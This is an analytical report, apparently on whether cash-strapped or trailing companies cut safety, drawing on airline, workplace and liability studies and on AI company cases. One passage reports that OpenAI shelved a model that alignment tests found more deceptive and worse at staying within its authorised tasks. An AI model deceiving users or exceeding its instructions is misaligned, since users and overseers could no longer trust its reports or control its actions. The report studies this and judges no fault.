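Suppose a $10 million engine overhaul would save an airline's owners $30 million on average in accident costs and lost business. If the airline has only $4 million and no bank will lend it the rest, it skips the overhaul even though its owners want it. A second airline has the $10 million but owes far more than its assets are worth. Its owners skip the overhaul because most of the benefit would go to lenders and accident victims, and they instead spend the money on a fare war that might save the company.

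The two airlines look the same to an outsider because both have weak accounts and worn engines. If each received another $10 million, the first would overhaul its engines, while the second would probably spend the money on the fare war unless it was enough to make the company solvent. Making the owners pay for more of the harm could change the second airline's decision, but it would not help the first, which still would not have the money for the overhaul.

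Researchers cannot distinguish between these airlines by only comparing profits with accidents. They need a case in which either the companies' cash or their owners' liability changed, but not both. Even then, extra cash gives the owners more to lose as well as more to spend.

### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses). She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. A margin that was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

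Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, which would produce this pattern even if an airline's finances had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the years, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. It was concentrated among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. She found no clear link at the six largest. She suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money and that regulators may watch them more closely.

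The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The overall estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p of about 0.07), and Rose could not tell whether airlines lacked money, took advantage of limited liability or cared less about their reputations when profits were low. A 1997 study by Georges Dionne and co-authors came closer to separating these explanations. It found some evidence that debt affected accident risk, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. The owners of those airlines had the most reason to gamble, but the airlines may also have had the least cash.

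In a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university that publicised the work. Each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The most dangerous airlines were those close to their targets, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they met them. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. His result is compatible with Rose's, because an airline can make little money and still be close to its own goal, but it suggests that a sharp fall in profits can make a company more careful.

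Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines' service quality fell in financial distress but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. They measured lost baggage and late arrivals, and allowed for poor service causing financial trouble as well as resulting from it. A shortage of cash explains this pattern best, because Chapter 11 halts most debt collection and leaves more money to run the airline. Quality should have been worse in bankruptcy if airlines had cut it because their owners had nothing left to lose. However, an airline trying to keep its customers might fix only the baggage, because passengers notice a lost suitcase but cannot see a worn engine part.

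### Factories and mines

Injuries at work are much more common than plane crashes, which makes them easier to study. The two best-known studies disagree about debt.

*Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) used records of American safety inspections in 13 industries from 1972 to 1987. Among companies with the lowest operating margins, those with higher margins had safer workplaces. But among companies with fairly low margins, those with more debt also had safer workplaces, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of gambling predicts.

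An earlier version of the paper, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, covers 5,492 inspections at 793 plants, and its result depends on the method. When they compared plants with each other, more debt was associated with a higher number of serious violations. Once they allowed for lasting differences between plants, more debt was associated with fewer serious violations at low-margin companies. They thought managers might be trying to avoid the costs of bankruptcy, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model. Only about 10% of companies in distress are liquidated, and shareholders often keep something after a bankruptcy, so the owners of a struggling company may still have a stake to protect.

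A less reassuring explanation is that indebted companies may prefer to invest in equipment because lenders can inspect and seize it, as Golbe and Filer point out. American safety rules also concentrate on equipment, so a company could replace its machine guards and pass the inspection while cutting training.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, counted injuries instead of violations. They matched government records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Future debt did not predict injuries, so the injuries were probably not causing the borrowing.

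They then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The table scales the results to a change in annual cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Implied change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply | 8.7% fewer | Companies with foreign profits may differ in other ways |
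| Companies had debts to refinance when credit dried up in 2008 | 11.9% more | Injuries at the two groups were already on different paths |
| Higher oil prices brought cash to oil companies' other businesses | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

The actual events were smaller than this, and the tax holiday and the credit crisis each changed injuries by less than 3% of the average rate. Still, the three tests covered different companies and found effects in the same direction, and no single hidden cause easily explains all three results.

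Cohn and Wardlaw attribute the injuries to a lack of money. Spending on safety pays off slowly and is hard to justify to investors, so it is easy to cut. They estimate that each extra injury cost a company's owners about $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other costs. If that rough estimate is right, most of these companies lost money by neglecting safety. But most were solvent, so the study provides little evidence about owners who have nothing left to lose.

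Other research supports the idea that cash affects safety. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that American companies had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or earlier, while future cash flow was unrelated to spills. Two natural experiments gave the same result.

Pressure for cuts can come from lenders as well as owners. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that when companies broke a condition of their loans, the cost-cutting their lenders demanded led to more injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees. Lenders may stop a company from making a wild bet, but cutting maintenance can help them get their money back.

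More money does not always make workers safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how changes in world prices affected safety at American metal mines. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules, apparently because each hour spent on safety now meant losing more valuable output. But injuries fell when mines received more cash without their output becoming more valuable. A shortage of money and a boom can therefore both make a workplace more dangerous.

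BP was also far from insolvent in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

### Product recalls

Workers can ask for higher pay if a job is dangerous, but customers often learn of a defect only after it hurts someone. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt, or closer to distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and severe recalls. To test whether financial strain caused the recalls, the researchers used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also compared companies that happened to have more or less debt falling due when the 2008 crisis began, and found that those with more debt due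 had more recalls.

Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, later confirmed that more debt was associated with more product failures among American manufacturers, but found the opposite among Chinese ones. They argue that lenders in China find it harder to enforce their claims, so indebted companies can keep investing, including in better products. If so, Chinese owners took more risk with their lenders' money while making their customers safer. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study of Chinese coal mines in which deaths rose with debt.

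Recalls are an imperfect measure because companies partly choose when to announce them. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, suggests that vehicle makers time safety recalls around the dates their debts fall due. The American road safety regulator did not time its investigations that way. Delaying a recall until after refinancing is closer to a deliberate gamble than anything in the accident studies, because the manufacturer already knows about the defect and leaves drivers at risk to improve its own chances.

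### Do companies near failure make riskier investments?

If owners near failure want to gamble, they should also choose riskier investments. Erik Gilje tested this in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) with oil and gas companies, which can drill near known reserves or explore for new ones at much greater risk. He found that companies reduced their investment risk as they approached distress. They did the same when their debt burden changed for reasons outside their control, and data on individual projects showed that managers had chosen the safer investments.

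The reduction was greatest at companies with bank loans or debts due soon. Banks watch borrowers more closely than bondholders do, and a company that must refinance next year has to show lenders it is still a safe borrower. Managers may also have been protecting their jobs, or the companies may have lacked the money to explore.

Other studies conflict with Gilje's findings. Assaf Eisdorfer (2008) found that distressed American companies invested more when markets were volatile, while healthy ones invested less, as one would expect if owners of companies near failure benefit from uncertainty. Kevin Aretz, Shantanu Banerjee and Oksana Pryshchepa (2019) studied companies that hurricanes had pushed closer to failure, and reported that moderately distressed ones moved into riskier lines of business. Whether companies gamble may therefore depend on how close they are to failure and on who has lent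 to them.

Gilje's result is good evidence against the idea that distressed companies always gamble, but it concerns bets with the company's own money, where only investors lose if a well is dry. An oil company that stopped exploring and also postponed pipeline repairs would look more cautious by Gilje's measure, even though the postponed repairs could endanger other people.

### When the law changes what owners can lose

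Other economists have studied how companies behave when their owners must pay for more or less of the harm they cause, which is the best way to detect deliberate risk-taking. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied industries that exposed workers to substances that can cause cancer decades later. They suspected that large companies were leaving this work to small ones, which would have few assets for victims to claim. Between 1967 and 1980, the number of small companies grew faster in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

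The effect is very large, but the evidence for its cause is indirect. Dangerous industries may have had other reasons to split into small companies, such as new technology. Ringleb and Wiggins also did not measure whether the work became more dangerous once small companies did it.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured the harm more directly in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). They studied the 1998 Bestfoods ruling, which protected parent companies from some claims over their subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional courts had previously made it easier to hold parents liable, so the ruling gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere. Toxic emissions from subsidiaries of the newly protected parents then rose by 5% to 9% compared with other subsidiaries.

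The ruling took no cash from anyone, so a sudden shortage of money cannot explain the increase in emissions. Production did not rise enough to explain it either. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control because their parents no longer had to pay for as much of the damage. The main weakness of this evidence is that companies report their own emissions to the government, and their reporting habits could have changed.

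*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019) studied a change in the opposite direction. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds, which are guarantees that the state can claim if a producer fails to plug its wells or clean up. Small producers could no longer avoid the whole bill by going bankrupt, and companies selling bonds had reason to charge risky producers more. About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, mostly those with poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%, and environmental damage also fell.

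Boomhower compared producers just before and after they had to comply, so the change is hard to attribute to the oil price or the weather. But a bond costs money, and some producers may have left because they could not afford one. The state also knew roughly what plugging a well would cost, while nobody has a comparable figure for an AI disaster.

### The railway at Lac-Mégantic

Statistics can show that limited liability makes companies less careful on average, but not how an individual disaster happens. On the night of 6 July 2013, a train carrying crude oil rolled down a hill and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec. About 6 million litres of oil spilled, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed about 40 buildings.

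The train belonged to the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway, which had struggled financially since it was founded in 2003 out of another railway's bankruptcy. Canada's Transportation Safety Board traced the accident partly to a repair made eight months earlier to the lead locomotive's engine. A proper repair would have been slow and expensive, so the railway used an epoxy-like material that was too weak. The repair failed, and on the night of the accident the engine caught fire after the driver had parked the train. Firefighters shut the engine down, and the air brakes it supplied slowly lost pressure. The driver, working alone, had set only seven handbrakes when the train needed at least 17.

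The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance. Quebec alone later claimed C$409 million for its costs, so the insurance would have covered about 6% of that claim and left nothing for the families. The railway filed for bankruptcy in the United States and Canada a month after the accident. Its line was sold for less than US$16 million, and secured lenders had first claim on that money.

Victims and the province received a settlement of about C$450 million, but most of it came from other businesses, including oil companies and the makers and lessors of tank cars, which paid to end the lawsuits against them. If the railway had been the only company victims could sue, they would have received very little.

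Both explanations fit part of this history. The railway was short of money, and it saved money with a cheap repair and a one-person crew. Limited liability also protected its owners. But the precaution that would have stopped the train would have taken one man only a few more minutes. The Transportation Safety Board described a company with a weak safety culture that did not manage its risks properly, and it found no point at which anyone considered the risk of a disaster and accepted it. A company can be dangerous because nobody in charge bothers to find out how dangerous it is, and owners who would pay for little of the damage have less reason to find out.

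### Applying this evidence to AI

No one could repeat Rose's study with AI companies today. Her data covered 726 airline-years and about 980 accidents, and her main result was still uncertain. Twelve AI developers over five years would give only 60 company-years. Even if they had serious accidents as often as the airlines did, there would be about 80 accidents, and the estimate would be roughly three and a half times less precise. For disasters that might happen once in decades, a clean record at struggling developers would be almost no evidence that they were safe.

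Near misses can help measure safety because they are more common than accidents. In the 1980s, airlines had about 29 reported incidents for every accident. But Rose warned that careful airlines may report more of their incidents, and among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. An AI developer that tests thoroughly and publishes its failures could likewise appear less safe than one that doesn't look for them.

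The workplace studies probably understate the problem for rare disasters, because an injured employee costs the employer money fairly soon, while a stranger harmed by an AI model may never learn which company was responsible. Pollution is a closer comparison, and changes in liability measurably affected what companies did there. But we can't infer from a 5% to 9% rise in routine emissions how much more likely a catastrophe becomes.

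The mines that Charles and colleagues studied are a useful comparison for AI developers, because safeguards slow developers down more than they strain their budgets. The mines became more dangerous when each hour of output was worth more. On that evidence, a developer with booming sales might cut testing as readily as one that is short of cash, and giving it more money would not help.

The studies mostly predict that a start-up close to running out of money would neglect safety gradually, for example by leaving security jobs unfilled or putting off repairs to monitoring systems. They offer much less evidence about the bet that worries people most, in which a developer releases a flagship model early because only a success can save it. One successful model could transform an AI start-up's prospects, but most of the companies economists have studied had no such bet available. An airline, for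 example, cannot rescue itself by skipping an engine overhaul.

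## What AI companies short of money or behind their rivals have done

There are too few AI developers for a statistical study, but some individual cases are well documented. Character.AI ran out of money. Uber's self-driving unit and Elon Musk's xAI had rich backers but trailed their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leading developers. Both loosened their safety policies and later held back models.

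### Character.AI's losses

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or with characters they make up. It filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The table uses financial figures from a declaration to the court by its chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported by 404 Media and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

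| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue in any month, from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even after Character.ai halved its computing bill, the bill was $1.7 million more than the company had earned in its best month, and it still had to pay employees and lawyers. This supports the account in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company failed mainly because it was unprofitable, and the threat of damages made its position worse.

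Adams told the court that the company had tried to save itself by moving to cheaper chips, adapting models with public weights instead of building its own, and cutting staff. It began showing advertisements in mid-2025 and selling extras inside the app in early 2026. Many employees left because they doubted the company would last.

Any of these changes could have weakened safeguards. A company that adapts another developer's model starts with the refusals already trained into it, and further training can weaken them. Advertising earns more the longer people chat, and some lawsuits against Character.AI allege that its chatbots are addictive. A shrinking staff has less time to look for problems. But there is no public evidence that the cuts harmed anyone, and no equivalent of a factory's injury records that would reveal a gradual decline in safety.

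### Lawsuits and the limits on under-18s

Character.AI was under pressure to economise because of its losses, but lawsuits also pushed it to be more careful. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, and in September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents several of them, announced three more lawsuits against the company and its founders.

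About six weeks later, the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November 2025. They could still create stories and videos, and the company had already added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company called the new limits "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, told Bloomberg Government that he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

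Character.AI gave up its teenage users while it was failing, but this is weak evidence against the idea that failing companies gamble on safety, because it had little to gain by keeping them. About 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors, according to Hong (2026), *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. If those accounts had brought in a tenth of its revenue, that would have been at most about $500,000 a month, far too little to save the company. They may even have lost it money, because computing for the average user cost more than that user paid.

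Keeping them could also have been very expensive. After several lawsuits over children, the company could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the danger, and another death might have scared off any investor or buyer. This fits the theory that a company takes more care when it fears ruin from damages. But the company may also have wanted to act before Congress did, because US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

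A shortage of money also does not explain the harm that Garcia alleged. Her son died in February 2024, less than a year after investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion and more than two years before it went bankrupt. The company was already losing money, but it was growing fast and had not yet made the cuts that Adams described. If its safeguards were inadequate then, it was more likely because the company was rushing to grow, like the mines that became more dangerous when metal prices rose.

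### What the bankruptcy means for victims

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. The terms were secret, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). CNN counted five cases, including Garcia's, which the court dismissed in October, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Google was a defendant because of its links with Character.AI, whose founders it had hired in 2024. If Google paid part of the settlement, the families may have received more than Character.AI could have paid alone.

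People who sued later are in a weaker position. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a new case in August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy halted most private lawsuits against the company. Kentucky's *Complaint* also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. The bankruptcy would not normally protect them, but Kentucky would have to prove they were personally at fault.

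Character.AI is selling its assets in two parts. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Disney had already hired some Character.AI employees, who were helping to keep the platform running. Karandeep Anand, who became Character.AI's chief executive in 2025 partly to improve its reputation on safety, left to become Disney's chief technology officer in September 2026. He had secured that job before the company filed, and the founders had similarly secured their next jobs two years earlier.

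The chatbot business is going to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which its backers registered on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The company asked the court to keep the identity of the main backer secret. An auction raised the price from $10 million plus some liabilities to more than $32 million in cash and other benefits, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part is $24.7 million.

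The two sales would therefore raise $44.7 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Unless the company has other valuable assets, its creditors will not be repaid in full and its shareholders will get nothing. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them by the end of the month.

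Character.ai asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Its November contract with Smirks and Pangs also required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for conversations users had before the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). If the court agrees, anyone harmed before the sale will have to share the proceeds with the company's other creditors.

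The safeguards could also change, because the contract Rijo examined did not bind the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale. The company said the buyer was committed to its safety and privacy standards, and the final deal leaves out under-18s' accounts, which dozens of state attorneys general had objected to selling. The company had planned to close the platform if no acceptable buyer appeared, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

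### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber was far behind Waymo, Google's sister company, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The New York Times reported that month that Uber's cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The companies tested in different places and may have counted human takeovers differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap.

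Although Uber lost about $4.5 billion in 2017, it still had billions in cash and was not about to run out of money. But its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had said the company's survival depended on self-driving technology, because a rival with driverless taxis could charge much less than Uber.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in 2019. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid false alarms, since braking hard for no reason can also cause an accident.

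Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left the human operator as the last safeguard. In October 2017 Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, because it thought it no longer needed the second to record data. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found that removing the second operator had made this poor oversight more dangerous.

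The New York Times reported that Uber wanted to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that its Arizona team hoped to give the new chief executive a flawless ride in April. With one operator per car, Uber could test more cars with the same staff, and fewer sudden stops would make the technology look more advanced than it was. The NTSB did not say that Uber made these choices because it was behind.

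Uber was reckless to remove an operator because its cars needed help every few miles and nobody was checking its operators. Waymo had begun running some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017, so removing an operator was not reckless in itself. Competition is a plausible reason for Uber's haste, but a poorly managed unit might have made the same mistakes without a rival.

A lack of money is a less plausible reason. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and left Volvo's emergency braking on, and it could have afforded to do both from the start. In 2020 it handed the self-driving unit to a start-up called Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

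### xAI and Grok

xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on Musk's social network, X, after a change to its instructions. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without safety documents. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card six weeks after the release, along with a safety framework that it had promised to finish by May.

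A much worse failure began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, and said only about a week later that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

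xAI was spending heavily, but it was not about to fail. Bloomberg reported that it was using up about $1 billion a month in 2025. In January 2026, in the middle of the scandal, investors gave it another $20 billion, and SpaceX bought it the next month. It had far fewer users than ChatGPT, although Grok 4 led several benchmarks when it came out. xAI was therefore behind commercially but close to the front technically.

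There is some evidence that xAI cut safeguards to catch up. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the company had loosened its rules on sexual content to make Grok more popular, and that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta, another rich company with a trailing model, had internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

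But Musk also disliked safeguards for reasons unrelated to money or competition. Before he founded xAI, he had criticised other companies' chatbots as too politically correct. CNN reported in January 2026 that he had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok, and a former employee told The Verge that he equated safety with censorship. Mistral and Cohere were further behind than xAI and had much less money, but neither had a scandal on this scale.

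The missing model card is also hard to explain by competition. If xAI had already tested the model, publishing the results would have taken little time, so it would have gained almost nothing by leaving them out. Google, a much more cautious company, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its model card. A late model card may show that a company gives safety reporting low priority, more than that it is desperate.

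Looser rules on images, by contrast, could attract users immediately. Trailing its rivals probably made Musk's preference more profitable for xAI, but the preference seems to be the more important cause, because it explains both the missing documents and the images. Making owners pay for more of the harm might still influence an owner with such a preference. Giving xAI more money would not influence him, and the $20 billion it raised in January did not visibly change the company's approach.

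### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their safety measures may depend on what their competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for safety in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the rival's release has really changed the danger. OpenAI must also announce the change to its own requirements, judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that if criminals can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and "stronger than the rival's" is a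 low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI could also invoke the clause while leading, if a laggard had been reckless. In this way, a company with nothing to lose could lower standards across the industry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard can have this effect without releasing anything. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, so rumours and fear should be less likely to trigger it.

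Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic would not train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A footnote in the October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Time, it now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

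Anthropic's promise to delay therefore applies only when it is in the lead, though it can still choose to delay when it is behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about the risks of its models.

Under some assumptions, it is sensible for a company to pause only if it is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard that stopped would add nothing to safety. But a company must judge its own position, and if two developers are almost level, each may believe the other is ahead, in which case neither will pause. Armstrong and colleagues also expect the leader to take the greatest risks when the race is close.

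Neither company was short of money when it made these changes. OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round, and Anthropic had raised $30 billion two weeks earlier. The changes are some of the clearest evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments even at companies far from insolvency. However, weaker commitments don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards, since a company might drop a promise it no longer expects to keep and still test its models carefully.

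In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months previously, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said better automated tests had made the process more efficient.

### When leaders held back

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed themselves down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

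OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and trying to raise $30 billion at the time, so this is a useful test of whether a company that needs money will rush. OpenAI did not rush on this occasion, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the new model would have raised its sales by 5%. With sales of $10 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $230 million in revenue. A scandal that took 1% off the $1.25 trillion valuation it hoped for would cost its owners $12.5 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a scandal by even two percentage points.

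Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. A start-up with one unfinished model and five months of cash would have faced a much harder decision. A product that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back.

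In August, a month before OpenAI shelved the model, it reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to catastrophes. OpenAI probably didn't do this to save money, because safety salaries are a small part of its costs. Other teams may have taken over the preparedness team's tests. But if nobody has the job of looking for catastrophic risks, those risks may get less attention than faults that customers notice.

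OpenAI had broken up safety teams before, when it was even further ahead. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Apparently, a leading company can neglect long-term risks even when it isn't desperate.

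Anthropic had more money than ever when it delayed training its next model. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training a large model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

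This is what the survival motive would lead a company with large future profits to do, and what Fudenberg and Koh predict a leader will do. The training delay may have been a fairly small sacrifice, though. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The pause on releases may prove a larger sacrifice, because Anthropic loses sales for as long as it lasts.

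### What can be learned from so few cases

The table sets each company's position beside what it did.

| Company | Short of money? | Behind its rivals? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017–18 | No | Yes | Removed an operator and delayed emergency braking |
| Character.AI, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Restricted under-18s, but cut staff and switched to cheaper models |
| xAI, 2025–26 | No | In users | Published safety tests late and loosened limits on images |
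| OpenAI, 2025 | No | No | Made its safeguards depend partly on rivals |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Needed new capital | No | Reportedly disbanded a safety team, then shelved a model |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | No | No | Promised to delay only when ahead |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | No | No | Delayed training and releases |

These cases show that a failing company does not always loosen its safeguards, since Character.AI tightened the one that mattered most in its lawsuits. They also show that companies that aren't behind sometimes weaken their safety commitments. But the table cannot show how much more likely a company is to cut corners when it is behind, partly because some cases never become public. Uber and xAI are well known because people were hurt. A laggard that skipped a test and got away with it would probably not appear in the table, and neither would one that quietly delayed a dangerous model.

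The evidence on leaders has a different bias. Companies readily announce that they have delayed a model for safety, but rarely that they have shortened a test. Reporters usually learn about shorter tests from employees, and large, famous companies have more employees and attract more reporters, so an obscure start-up could halve its testing without anyone outside noticing.

Money trouble and falling behind often go together, but Uber and xAI were well funded when they were behind, and both had serious safety failures. This suggests falling behind can be dangerous even when a company has enough money. But two companies with unusually aggressive founders are not a fair sample of companies that are behind, although Kalanick had already left Uber when it removed the second operator.

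The best test of the gambling theory would be a developer with a powerful model, a few months of cash and no buyer, but no such case is on record yet. Inflection's founders joined Microsoft before their company reached that point. Character.AI had stopped building its own large models before it went bankrupt, so by then it had no new flagship model to gamble on.

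## Liability and insurance rules that put the cost back on owners

The owners in the worked example rush a release because they keep the gains while other people bear most of the losses. Lawmakers can shift those losses back to the owners in several ways, but most work better on a healthy company than on an insolvent one, whose owners have little left for a court or an insurer to take.

### Strict liability

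In the United States, people hurt by an AI system usually have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. That is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, they would have to prove only that the developer's activity caused the harm. American courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

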